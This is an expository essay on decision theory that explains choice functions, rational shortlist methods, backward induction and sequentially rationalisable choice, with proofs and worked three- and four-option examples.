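# Choice by sequential procedures and game trees, and which choice functions ordered search can generate

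## Choice functions and the question of what a procedure can generate

In economics and decision theory, a choice function records which option a decision maker picks from each possible set of options. The textbook explanation is that the person ranks all options in a single order and picks the highest-ranked one available. But people often decide in steps. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a traveller who first eliminates every resort that costs more and has fewer stars than another, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Such choices can depend on the order in which the person eliminates options, and can violate patterns that always hold when people choose from a single ranking.

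Several models describe elimination in a fixed order. In Manzini and Mariotti's *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), the decision maker applies a list of criteria one after another. In Apesteguia and Ballester's *Choice by sequential procedures* (2013), she compares options two at a time, following a route that determines which pair comes first. Another approach places the options at the ends of a game tree and solves it backwards from the end. For each procedure, we can ask which choice functions it can produce and which it cannot produce under any criteria, route or tree.

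### Menus, choice functions and rankings

Let X be a finite set of options. A menu is a non-empty subset of X from which the decision maker must choose exactly one option. A choice function c assigns to every menu A a single member of A, written c(A). If X = {1, 2, 3}, the only menus that call for a decision are the three pairs and the full set, so four values describe a choice function. One example is c({1,2}) = 1, c({1,3}) = 1, c({2,3}) = 2 and c({1,2,3}) = 1. When c({x,y}) = x, we say that x beats y. In the example, 1 beats both other options and 2 beats 3.

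A choice function specifies what a person would pick from every possible menu. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of a worker looking for a job. A full description of her behaviour covers her pick from all the jobs in the world and from any smaller set of offers she might receive. The number of possible choice functions is the product of the sizes of all the menus. For three options that is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24. For four it is 20,736, and for five it is more than 309 billion, as Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson calculate in *Bounded rationality is rare* (2022).

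The procedures in this literature work with rankings of varying strictness. Write x ≻ y for "x ranks above y".

- A **linear order** ranks every pair of options and is transitive, meaning that x ≻ y and y ≻ z together imply x ≻ z. Example: 1 ≻ 2, 2 ≻ 3, 1 ≻ 3.
- An **acyclic relation** may leave pairs unranked, but no chain of rankings ever leads back to its starting point. Example: 1 ≻ 2 and 2 ≻ 3, with 1 and 3 unranked.
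- An **asymmetric relation** only has to avoid ranking the same pair both ways. Example: 1 ≻ 2, 2 ≻ 3, 3 ≻ 1, which runs in a circle.

Every linear order is acyclic and every acyclic relation is asymmetric, but neither converse holds, as Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) note in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*. On three options there are 27 asymmetric relations, since each of the three pairs can be ranked either way or left unranked. Two of these relations contain a cycle. The other 25 are acyclic, and six of those are linear orders.

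The differences matter when someone uses a relation to eliminate every option on a menu that ranks below another available option. A linear order leaves exactly one option. An acyclic relation leaves at least one. If we start from any option and keep moving to one that ranks above it, we can never return to an earlier option, and since the menu is finite, we must eventually reach an option that nothing available outranks. Several options may survive, as both members of {1, 3} do in the acyclic example above. The circular relation eliminates every member of {1, 2, 3}. So a linear order yields a choice function by itself, while an acyclic relation will usually need a further criterion to select a single option.

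### When one ranking explains everything

A choice function is rational if there is a linear order such that the function chooses the highest-ranked option from every menu. Any linear order qualifies, and Osborne and Rubinstein point out that even a person who always chooses whatever causes her the most pain is rational in this sense. The choices from pairs determine the order uniquely, so *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) treats rational choice functions and linear orders as interchangeable.

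By a classical theorem, a choice function is rational exactly when the option chosen from a menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it, so rationality can be tested directly on the choices without searching for a ranking. Economists call the condition on smaller menus property α or independence of irrelevant alternatives. Giarlotta and colleagues trace the property to Chernoff in 1954, and *Irrational Random Utility Models* credits the theorem to Sen in 1971.

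Choosing the best option under a ranking satisfies property α, because the best option in a large menu is still the best after other options are removed. For the converse, Osborne and Rubinstein construct the ranking from the choices. They rank c(X) first and call it a₁, then remove it, call the choice from the remaining options a₂, and repeat until all n options are ranked. For any menu A, let aₘ be the highest-ranked member of A. Every member of A is in {aₘ, aₘ₊₁, …, aₙ}, and aₘ is the choice from that set by construction. Since A is a subset of that set and contains aₘ, property α implies that aₘ is also the choice from A, so the choice from every menu is its highest-ranked option.

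Rubinstein and Salant give property α a procedural reading. Suppose someone picks a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}. If she faces all three at once, she takes a, but if she must first decide whether to take c, declines it, and then chooses between a and b, she ends up with b. When property α holds, this cannot happen, and the order of her decisions does not affect the result.

Another argument is that breaking the property costs money. Suppose the same person has a. She will pay a little to exchange it for b if b is the only thing on offer. If she can then exchange b for either a or c, she is choosing from all three, so she pays again to go back to a. Osborne and Rubinstein, who present this "money pump", note that it works only on someone who fails to notice the exploitation, and they leave readers to decide how persuasive that is. The argument concerns how people ought to choose and does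 not bear on which choice functions a given procedure produces.

### The four types on three options

The 24 choice functions on three options reduce to four types if we ignore how the options are labelled. *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2013) lists one representative of each. The names in the left-hand column are for convenience.

| Type | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | Pattern |
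| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | The option that beats both others wins |
| Cycle | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1; one of them wins |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 beats both others, but 2 wins |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 loses to both others, but 3 wins |

Counting the possible choices shows that the list is complete. Of the eight possible ways to choose from the pairs, six form a linear order and two form a cycle. With a linear order, the choice from the full set can be the top, middle or bottom option, which gives 6 × 3 = 18 functions in three types of six. With a cycle, no option has a special position, so all 2 × 3 = 6 functions are relabellings of one another.

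Each type has exactly six members because, as Giarlotta and colleagues prove, a choice function on n options always has n! distinct relabellings. If a relabelling changed some labels but left the function unchanged, the option chosen from the menu of exactly those options whose labels change would have to keep its label, which is a contradiction. With four options there are therefore 20,736 / 24 = 864 types, still only one of them rational. The rational share falls from a quarter with three options to about 0.12% with four and roughly four in ten billion with five.

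The three irrational types violate property α in different ways. In the cycle type, 1 wins from the full set but loses to 3 in a pair. In the middle type, 2 wins from the full set but loses to 1 in a pair. The bottom type violates the property twice, because the winner from the full set loses both of its pairwise comparisons.

Familiar stories illustrate both the middle and bottom types. Osborne and Rubinstein retell one from Luce and Raiffa (1957), about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who prefers salmon to steak. The waiter returns to say that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but he switches to steak because a kitchen that serves them probably cooks good steak. Without the snails, and with salmon as 1, steak as 2 and frog's legs as 3, his choices are of the middle type. For the bottom type, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a partygoer who would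 rather go to either of two close friends than to a third host. The two friends are on bad terms, so if all three invite her, she goes to the third host to avoid taking sides.

These people may be perfectly rational, and the description of their options may be at fault. If steak in a first-rate restaurant and steak in a doubtful one are separate options in the set X, a single ranking seems to account for the diner's choices. But a choice function treats an option as the same thing in every menu, and in some cases it isn't obvious that the option has changed. In an online experiment that Osborne and Rubinstein report, with about 1,300 answers to each question, 52% chose camera B over camera A. When the menu also included camera C, which was worse than B on both listed attributes, B's share rose to 68%, while only 2% chose C. Anyone who would choose A from either pair containing it, but B from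 all three, has a choice function of the middle type.

### What it means to generate a choice function

A procedure has parameters, such as the criteria and their order, or the shape of a tree and the rankings at its nodes. It generates a choice function c if the same setting of those parameters returns c(A) from every menu A. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, for example, the decision maker must apply the same set of relations to every choice problem. One working setting is enough to show that a procedure can generate c, but an impossibility result must rule out every setting.

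Generation concerns only the choices a procedure produces, so a procedure that searches in a fixed order and looks nothing like maximisation can still generate only rational choice functions. For example, an employer might interview candidates in a fixed order and hire the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Osborne and Rubinstein show that her choices always follow a linear order that ranks the satisfactory candidates first, in interview order, and then the unsatisfactory ones in reverse interview order. If she interviews 1, 2 and 3 in turn and only 3 is good enough, she chooses as if her ranking were 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1.

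Other simple rules do generate the middle type. Suppose a voter lines up candidates 1, 2 and 3 from left to right and always picks the median, or the more left-wing of the two middle candidates when the number is even. She picks 1 from {1, 2} and from {1, 3}, and 2 from {2, 3} and from the full set.

### Backward induction on a small tree

Backward induction is the standard way to solve a game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Osborne and Rubinstein introduce it with a firm deciding whether to enter a market. If the firm stays out, the game ends. If it enters, the incumbent either fights a price war or cooperates. The tree has two decision points and three end points, labelled 1 (out), 2 (fight) and 3 (cooperate).

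The method starts at the last decision. In the original example, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 2 from cooperating, so after entry it would cooperate. We replace that branch with its result and move back one step. The entrant compares a payoff of 1 from staying out with 2 from cooperation, and enters. With no ties, the method always gives a single outcome. Game theorists call the resulting plan a subgame perfect equilibrium, because no player could gain by choosing differently at any point in the tree, including points that play never reaches.

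We get a choice function from the tree by removing the end points that are not on the menu, along with any branches that then lead nowhere, and solving what is left. With the original payoffs, this choice function is rational, with ranking 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2. If only the incumbent's preference changes, so that it prefers fighting to cooperating, the entrant's ranking is still 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2.

- From {1, 2, 3}, the incumbent would fight, so the entrant compares 1 with 2 and stays out. The outcome is 1.
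- From {1, 2}, the entrant makes the same comparison. The outcome is 1.
- From {1, 3}, fighting is impossible, so entry leads to cooperation. The outcome is 3.
- From {2, 3}, staying out is impossible, and the incumbent fights. The outcome is 2.

This is the cycle type, and the tree has the same shape and rankings as the one Bossert and Sprumont use for it. Each decision maker has a consistent ranking. The cycle arises because the incumbent, following its own preference, rules out cooperation before the entrant can compare it with staying out. Each option here appears at only one end point. The title of their paper refers to trees that may repeat an option, which are far more permissive.

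### A model that forbids nothing

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) propose a model at the opposite extreme from rational choice. The decision maker has several linear orders, and the choice from each menu need only be the best option under at least one of them. The ranking used may differ between menus, as if the menu carried information about the situation.

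Every choice function has an explanation of this kind, and with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. Let b be an option not chosen from the full set. For each other option a, one ranking places a first and b second. If a is chosen from a menu, the ranking headed by a explains the choice. If b is chosen, the menu cannot be the full set, so it lacks some option x, and b is the best available option under the ranking headed by x.

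For three options with b = 1, the construction gives 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2. These two rankings account for both the middle and the bottom rows of the table. They account for 16 of the 24 choice functions, because either option in any pair is ranked higher by one of them, and either 2 or 3 can be ranked first in the full set. Someone who knew both rankings could predict only that the person will not take 1 when all three options are available. Someone who could choose the rankings after seeing the choices would always find some that fit. An explanation that fits any behaviour gives no reason to believe that the person decides in the way it describes, so a useful model has to rule out some behaviour.

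Kalai and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings tends to zero. But the count is a poor guide to how simple a procedure is. Always choosing the second-best option needs only log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is ten for a thousand options. Always choosing the median is no harder to describe but needs more than 9,400 rankings for ten thousand options. The minimum number of rankings can also be hard to find. In *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) proved that the problem is NP-complete when the data may cover any collection of menus, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They found the task much more manageable when the data contain a single choice from every possible menu.

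Kalai and colleagues concede that the two-ranking account of Luce and Raiffa's diner is appealing because it is easy to say when each ranking applies. One applies when frog's legs are on the menu, and the other when they are not. Their count of rankings does not capture this, and they call for more structured forms of explanation. Models of ordered search add one kind of structure by fixing the order of elimination for all menus at once, which rules out some choice functions. For example, Apesteguia and Ballester's procedure of comparing pairs along a route generates the rational and cycle types but never the middle or bottom type.

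## Rational shortlist methods, which apply two criteria in a fixed order

The simplest way to fix an order of elimination is to have two criteria and always apply the same one first. In Manzini and Mariotti's model the decision maker has two rationales, each an asymmetric relation. Write x ≻₁ y when the first rationale ranks x above y, and x ≻₂ y when the second does. Faced with a menu, she removes every option that ≻₁ ranks below another option on the menu. What remains is her shortlist. She then removes every shortlisted option that ≻₂ ranks below another shortlisted option. If this leaves exactly one option from every menu, the resulting choice function is a rational shortlist method. In symbols, with max(A; ≻) for the members of A that no other member outranks,

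c(A) = max(max(A; ≻₁); ≻₂).

All the eliminations in a stage happen at once, so an option can eliminate another even if it is itself eliminated in that stage. For example, if 1 ≻₁ 2 and 2 ≻₁ 3, the shortlist from {1, 2, 3} is {1}, because 2 still eliminates 3 although the first rationale does not compare 1 with 3.

The first rationale must be acyclic, or some shortlist would be empty. The second can contain a cycle, as long as the first always removes one of the cycle's members. Rational choice is a special case in which either ≻₁ is a linear order and leaves a shortlist of one, or ≻₁ ranks nothing and ≻₂ is a linear order.

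### An arbitrator whose choices form a cycle

Manzini and Mariotti give the example of an arbitrator who has to pick one of three allocations. She first discards any allocation that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available allocation gives nobody less and somebody more. She then picks the fairest of the rest. Suppose there are two claimants, Ann and Ben, and the arbitrator judges fairness by the gap between their shares.

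| Allocation | Ann | Ben | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Allocation 2 dominates allocation 3, and there is no other case of dominance, so the first rationale contains only 2 ≻₁ 3. The second rationale is the fairness ranking 3 ≻₂ 1 ≻₂ 2.

- From {1, 2}, the first stage removes nothing. In the second, 1 eliminates 2. The choice is 1.
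- From {2, 3}, 2 eliminates 3 in the first stage. The choice is 2.
- From {1, 3}, the first stage removes nothing. In the second, 3 eliminates 1. The choice is 3.
- From {1, 2, 3}, 2 eliminates 3 in the first stage, and then 1 eliminates 2. The choice is 1.

This is the cycle type. The arbitrator prefers 3 to 1 on grounds of fairness, but when 2 is available, it eliminates 3 before she can compare 3 with 1. The market-entry tree with the aggressive incumbent uses the same two rankings and gives the same choices. Manzini and Mariotti consider the arbitrator's method entirely reasonable and note that Koichi Tadenuma proposed it in 2002 as a rule for social choice.

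### Why people might decide in two steps

Experiments had repeatedly found cycles in people's pairwise choices, and psychologists had long described procedures that could produce them. Manzini and Mariotti cite Amos Tversky's "elimination by aspects" and the "fast and frugal heuristics" of Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, in which a person uses one cue after another to discard options until one is left. People use these procedures to save effort, because time is short and a complete ranking of all the options is hard to keep in mind. Manzini and Mariotti also cite marketing research in which consumers first decide which products to consider, then choose among them.

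These heuristics are non-compensatory, meaning that a good score on one criterion cannot make up for a bad score on another. For example, a cautious investor who first drops every portfolio riskier than another available one will not reconsider a dropped portfolio, even if its expected return is high.

Manzini and Mariotti also apply the model to choices over time. Suppose a woman discounts future money by 10% a year. Her first rationale is to choose the payment with the higher discounted value if the difference is more than 5. Otherwise, she uses her second rationale and takes the larger sum. Offered 100 now or 110 in two years, she compares 100 with about 89 and takes the 100. If both payments are delayed by ten more years, the discounted values are about 35 and 31. The difference is now less than 5, so she takes the 110. Many people switch in this way, but someone who maximised discounted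 value at a constant rate never would.

### Two conditions on choices

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function is a rational shortlist method exactly when it satisfies two conditions, so we can check whether it is one without looking for the rationales.

- **Expansion.** If x wins from A and from B, then x wins from A ∪ B.
- **Weak WARP.** If x beats y, and x also wins from a larger menu containing y, then y does not win from any menu in between that contains both.

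Under Paul Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), if x is ever chosen from a menu containing y, then y is never chosen from a menu containing x. For choice functions defined on all menus, WARP is equivalent to property α, so it holds only for rational choice. Weak WARP allows some reversals. In Manzini and Mariotti's illustration, a diner picks steak over fish, and still picks steak when the menu adds a large selection of pizzas. Under Weak WARP, she then does not pick fish from a menu of steak, fish and a few of those pizzas. Extra dishes may give her a reason to reject steak, but if the long menu contains no such reason, a shorter menu drawn from it doesn't either.

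Expansion excludes the middle type. Since 1 is chosen from {1, 2} and from {1, 3}, expansion requires that it also be chosen from {1, 2, 3}, but 2 is chosen instead. The bottom type fails for the same reason. So on three options, the rational shortlist methods are the six rational choice functions and the six of the cycle type, which is half of the 24 possible choice functions.

Luce and Raiffa's diner is of the middle type, so no pair of rationales explains him. Two would be enough if the story were slightly different. Suppose that he ranks steak first, frog's legs second and salmon last whenever frog's legs are on the menu, and still picks salmon over steak when they are not. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, show that two rationales explain these choices. In the first, steak eliminates frog's legs and frog's legs eliminate salmon. In the second,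 salmon eliminates steak.

It takes four options to violate Weak WARP while satisfying Expansion. In Manzini and Mariotti's example:

- 1 wins from {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4};
- 2 wins from {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4};
- 3 wins from {3, 4} and {1, 3, 4};
- 4 wins from {1, 4}.

Here the choice function picks 1 from {1, 3} and from the full set, but picks 3 from {1, 3, 4}, which contains {1, 3} and is contained in the full set. Two rationales applied in a fixed order cannot produce these choices, but three can.

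### Why every shortlist method satisfies both conditions

To show that Expansion holds, suppose x is chosen from both A and B, and let y be any other member of A ∪ B, say one in A. We cannot have y ≻₁ x, because y would then have eliminated x from A. So x reaches the shortlist from A ∪ B. If y reaches it too, then nothing in A ∪ B outranks y under ≻₁, so nothing in A does, and y was also on the shortlist from A. We therefore cannot have y ≻₂ x, because y would have eliminated x from A at the second stage. Hence nothing eliminates x from A ∪ B at either stage.

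For Weak WARP, suppose x is chosen from {x, y} and from a larger menu A containing y. Let B be a subset of A that contains both x and y. Only x can eliminate y from {x, y}, so x ≻₁ y or x ≻₂ y. If x ≻₁ y, then x eliminates y from B in the first stage. Otherwise x ≻₂ y. Since x wins from A, nothing in A outranks it under ≻₁, so nothing in B does either. So x is on the shortlist from B and eliminates y in the second stage if y is also on the shortlist. In both cases, y does not win from B.

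### Building the rationales from the choices

For the converse we need to construct two rationales that work whenever the two conditions hold. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, credit Ariel Rubinstein with suggesting a simple construction, which replaced a longer one:

- x ≻₁ y if y never wins from any menu that contains x;
- x ≻₂ y if x beats y.

Both relations are asymmetric. If x ≻₁ y and y ≻₁ x both held, nothing could win from {x, y}.

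Let x be the winner from some menu A. The main step is to show that any z in A that beats x is eliminated in the first stage. Suppose some such z survives. Then no y in A satisfies y ≻₁ z, which means that for every other y in A, z wins from some menu containing y. By Expansion, z also wins from the union of these menus, which contains A. The union cannot equal A, because x wins from A. So it is larger than A, and since z beats x and wins from this larger menu, Weak WARP implies that x cannot win from A, a contradiction.

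No alternative in A removes x in the first stage, because x wins from a menu that contains all of A. Every alternative that beats x is gone by the second stage, so none removes x there. Since x beats every other alternative still on the shortlist, it eliminates them all.

Applying the recipe to the arbitrator's choices gives 1 ≻₁ 2 and 2 ≻₁ 3 for the first rationale, and the cycle 1 ≻₂ 2, 2 ≻₂ 3, 3 ≻₂ 1 for the second. These relations reproduce all four of her choices, but they differ from the criteria she used. Her first criterion did not compare 1 with 2, and her fairness ranking had no cycle.

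### Twelve explanations of one cycle

Recovering the two rationales from choices is much harder than recovering a single linear order. Using a computer search, Akgün and Gerasimou found 12 different pairs of asymmetric rationales that explain the three-option cycle, a case small enough to count by hand.

Since 1 wins from the full set, neither 2 nor 3 can outrank it under ≻₁. But 3 beats 1 in a pair, so 3 ≻₂ 1. The first stage must therefore remove 3 from the full set. Only 2 can remove it, since 1 loses to 3 in a pair, so 2 ≻₁ 3. Either stage can account for the choice of 1 over 2.

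| First rationale | Second rationale must contain | Pairs it may rank freely | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 ≻₁ 3 | 3 ≻₂ 1, 1 ≻₂ 2 | {2, 3} | 3 |
| 2 ≻₁ 3, 1 ≻₁ 2 | 3 ≻₂ 1 | {2, 3}, {1, 2} | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The second rationale can rank a "free" pair either way or not at all, because the first always removes one of its two alternatives before the second stage. Two of the 12 pairs of rationales include a cyclic relation. In nine, both relations are acyclic but at least one is not transitive. The arbitrator's is the only pair in which both relations are transitive.

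The difference between the two rows has practical meaning, but most of the other differences don't, because they concern comparisons that the person never makes. Manzini and Mariotti describe a commuter who chooses among three routes, looking first at traffic and then at length. She takes route 1 over route 2 either because it has less traffic or because it is shorter, and we cannot tell which from her choices.

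### What the choices still tell us

Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, give two tests that identify exactly which comparisons belong to every pair of rationales that fits a given rational shortlist method.

- We must have a ≻₂ b if a beats b but b wins from some larger menu containing a. If a outranked b in the first rationale, b could never win with a present.
- We must have a ≻₁ b if b wins from some menu, and adding a makes a third option, d, win instead. Nothing in the larger menu outranks d under ≻₁, so d was already on the shortlist from the smaller menu, where b eliminated it. For d to win now, something must have removed b in the first stage, and a is the only newcomer.

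In the cycle, adding 2 to {1, 3} changes the choice from 3 to 1, so 2 ≻₁ 3. Since 3 is chosen over 1 from the pair but 1 is chosen from the full set, 3 ≻₂ 1. Neither test shows which criterion ranks 1 above 2.

Dutta and Horan prove that nothing more can be learned. We can assign each pairwise choice that passes neither test to either stage, independently of the others, without changing the choice function. Rubinstein's construction puts all these choices in the first rationale, which makes that rationale as large as possible.

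Sometimes no pairs are left to assign to a rationale. For example, with four options, the first rationale could have 1 ≻₁ 2, 2 ≻₁ 3 and 3 ≻₁ 4, and the second 3 ≻₂ 1, 4 ≻₂ 1 and 2 ≻₂ 4. Exactly one rationale ranks each pair, and that ranking determines the choice from the pair. The choices from larger menus are as follows.

| Menu | Shortlist | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 1, 4 | 4 |
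| {1, 3, 4} | 1, 3 | 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 1 |

Each of the six comparisons passes one of the tests. For instance, adding 3 to {1, 2, 4} moves the choice from 4 to 1, so 3 ≻₁ 4. An observer could therefore work out from the choices alone which stage settles each pair. But if the choice from the full set were 4 instead of 1, which is also consistent with two rationales, the comparison of 4 with 1 could belong to either stage.

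The tests also show when acyclic rationales are enough. The theorem allows the rationales to be any asymmetric relations, and Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, note that some rational shortlist methods need a cyclic second rationale. They need one exactly when the comparisons that the choices force into the second rationale form a cycle. Otherwise, we can put those comparisons in the second rationale and the rest in the first, which is always acyclic.

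### Requiring the rationales to be transitive

The general model departs from standard theory both by using a shortlist and by permitting some very odd preferences, so it may be unclear which of them causes a cycle. Au and Kawai rule out the odd preferences by requiring ≻₁ to be transitive and ≻₂ to be a linear order. Any anomaly must then come from the shortlisting.

The arbitrator's rationales meet this requirement, so people with consistent criteria can still choose in cycles. The requirement excludes no choice functions when there are three options, but it excludes some when there are four.

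Suppose ≻₁ is transitive and x ≻₁ y. Then x eliminates everything that y eliminates, so removing y never changes the choice from a menu that contains x. Now suppose x is chosen from {x, y}, but removing y from some larger menu containing x changes the choice. Then x must have beaten y in the second stage, so x ≻₂ y. Since ≻₂ is a linear order, comparisons inferred in this way cannot form a cycle. Au and Kawai call this condition No Binary Chain Cycles and prove that a rational shortlist method has rationales of the required kind exactly when it satisfies the condition.

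Their example of a violation is the four-option choice function from the table above, with different labels. The menu {1, 2, 3} gives 1, but without 2 it gives 3, so we would need 1 ≻₂ 2. The menu {1, 2, 4} gives 4. Without 1 it gives 2, and without 4 it gives 1, so we would also need 4 ≻₂ 1 and 2 ≻₂ 4. These three comparisons form a cycle. The problem also appears in the first rationale, which contains 1 ≻₁ 2, 2 ≻₁ 3 and 3 ≻₁ 4. Transitivity would add 1 ≻₁ 4, but 4 beats 1.

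Transitivity also reduces the number of explanations, from 12 to one for the three-option cycle, but sometimes more than one pair of rationales still fits. For these cases, Au and Kawai find a smallest and a largest possible first rationale, and show that only one second rationale is compatible with the smallest. These two first rationales differ most for rational choice functions, where the smallest ranks nothing and the largest is the complete ranking. So someone who never violates property α may be shortlisting to any degree, or not at all. Horan (2016), in *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Choice*, also studies methods with two transitive rationales, and argues that even this simple version can account for a wide range of observed behaviour.

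### Is the two-stage story the right one?

Choices can fit a rational shortlist method perfectly even if nobody applied two criteria. Akgün and Gerasimou list 11 ways to explain the three-option cycle by limited attention instead. In one, the person has a single ranking, 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, and notices every available option except 1 in the menu {1, 3}. She then picks 3 from that menu by oversight and would be better off with 1, whereas on the arbitrator's account she picks 3 because it is fairer.

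The two stages can be interpreted in different ways. Au and Kawai point out that the first rationale could be the person's real but incomplete preference, with the second as a tie-breaking rule. They note that the first could also be a crude way to cut down the menu, with the second as her real preference. Which interpretation is right affects whether a change in the menu makes her better off. Dutta and Horan consider a seller who adds a decoy, a product the customer does not buy but which changes what she buys. In the cycle, adding 2 to {1, 3} moves her from 3 to 1. Every pair of rationales that fits has 3 ≻₂ 1, so if the second rationale is her real preference, the decoy has harmed her. If the first is her real preference, it must leave 1 and 3 unranked, and we have no grounds to say that she is worse off.

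Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging welfare from choices alone, counting a as better than b only if b is never chosen from a menu that contains a. For rational shortlist methods, as Dutta and Horan show, this relation is the largest possible first rationale, the one Rubinstein's construction uses. It contains none of the comparisons that the choices force into the second rationale. So anyone who uses it to judge welfare is in effect treating the first rationale as the real preference. Rubinstein and Salant argue more generally that economic models need mental entities such as preferences. They want economists to study models in which choosing something does not always mean preferring it.

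I think the objection succeeds against any claim to have discovered how a person thinks, but it leaves the theorem alone.

Someone whose choices violate Expansion or Weak WARP is not applying two fixed rationales, however we interpret those rationales. Dutta and Horan recommend inferring preferences only from the comparisons shared by every pair of rationales that fits the choices, unless there is an independent reason to go further.

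Under two-stage models, choices may reveal very little about a person's preferences. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, examined a large class of models in which a person shortlists options from a menu and then applies her preferences to the shortlist. In their experimental data, choices revealed on average about one of 45 possible preference comparisons under the most informative of the established models, compared with 28 under rational choice. They attribute this to the way these models describe the first stage and do not think two-stage choice itself is the problem.

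## Sequentially rationalisable choice with any number of criteria

Manzini and Mariotti's commuter looks at traffic and then at length, and she might well go on to consider scenery. In the general model the list of rationales ≻₁, ≻₂, …, ≻ₖ can have any finite length, and each rationale works on what the earlier ones have left. Write M₀(A) = A for the whole menu, and

Mᵢ(A) = max(Mᵢ₋₁(A); ≻ᵢ)

for the options that remain after stage i. The list generates c if Mₖ(A) contains only c(A), for every menu A. A rational shortlist method is the case k = 2.

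Manzini and Mariotti let each rationale be any asymmetric relation, whereas Apesteguia and Ballester require each to be acyclic. The two definitions are not equivalent when the list of rationales is long enough, so here "sequentially rationalisable" on its own means that the rationales are acyclic.

### What a third criterion adds

In the four-option choice function that violates Weak WARP, 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. From larger menus, 1 wins whenever 1 and 2 are both available, 2 wins from {2, 3, 4}, and 3 wins from {1, 3, 4}. Manzini and Mariotti find three rationales that generate these choices:

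- 1 ≻₁ 2, 2 ≻₁ 3 and 2 ≻₁ 4;
- 3 ≻₂ 4 and 4 ≻₂ 1;
- 1 ≻₃ 3.

From {1, 3}, the first two rationales remove nothing, and 1 beats 3 at the third stage. Adding 4 changes the choice to 3, because at the second stage 4 eliminates 1 and 3 eliminates 4. Adding 2 as well changes the choice back to 1, because the first rationale then removes everything except 1.

Expansion can fail too. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, 4 wins from {1, 2, 4} and from {1, 3, 4}, but 3 wins from {1, 2, 3, 4}. Three rationales, applied in order, generate these choices. The first contains only 2 ≻₁ 1, the second has 4 ≻₂ 1, 1 ≻₂ 3, 3 ≻₂ 2 and 4 ≻₂ 2, and the third has 3 ≻₃ 4. Only 3 beats 4 in a pair, and in {1, 3, 4}, 1 eliminates 3 under the second rationale, before the third applies. In the full set, 2 eliminates 1 under the first rationale, so 3 survives the second and then eliminates 4 under the third.

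### What no number of criteria can produce

Some choice functions cannot be generated by a list of any length. Manzini and Mariotti show that every choice function in the general model, even when the rationales need only be asymmetric, satisfies a weaker form of Expansion that they call Always Chosen. This condition requires that an option that beats every other member of a menu in pairs also wins from the menu. Suppose x beats every other member in pairs. For each rival y, the first rationale on the list that ranks x and y must rank x higher, since otherwise y would have won from {x, y}. So y can never eliminate x, because before any rationale ranks y above x, an earlier one has ranked x above y and eliminated y if it was still there.

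This rules out the middle and bottom types, however many criteria are used. Manzini and Mariotti mention a hungry but polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the smaller of any two slices but the middle one of three, even though she would choose the smallest over either of the others in a pair. Her rule is simple and sensible, but no list of criteria of this kind can reproduce it.

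Always Chosen also implies that a sequentially rationalisable choice function either is rational or has a cycle in its pairwise choices. If there is no cycle, the pairwise choices form a linear order, so every menu has a member that beats all the others. By Always Chosen, that member is chosen, so the choice function is rational. An observer who finds no cycle in the pairwise choices but a reversal in a larger menu can therefore reject the model without testing any rationales.

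### The test for three rationales

If someone applies three rationales in sequence, her choices after the first stage must be consistent with a rational shortlist method. Let g(A) be the set of options that the first rationale leaves in menu A. Manzini and Mariotti use the observation about later stages to show that three rationales can generate a choice function c exactly when some g has the following properties.

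- g keeps x in a menu if and only if it keeps x in each pair consisting of x and another member of that menu.
- The choice from g(A) is the same as the choice from A.
- Among the reduced menus g(A), if x beats y and x wins from each of several menus, then y does not win from any menu that contains both and lies inside their union.

The first property implies that a single relation generates g, by a theorem of Amartya Sen. The third combines Expansion and Weak WARP in a form that still applies when some menus are missing.

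To apply the test, we have to search for g. In the Weak WARP example, each of the six pairwise choices can be in the first rationale or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 candidates. But 4 cannot eliminate 1 at the first stage, because 1 wins from the full set, and 1 cannot eliminate 3 there, because 3 wins from {1, 3, 4}. That leaves 16 candidates. Suppose we put all four remaining comparisons in the first rationale. Then 3 eliminates 4 from {1, 3, 4}, and 1 then beats 3, although 3 should be chosen. So 4 has to stay long enough to eliminate 1. Moving the comparison of 3 with 4 to the second stage allows this and gives the list above.

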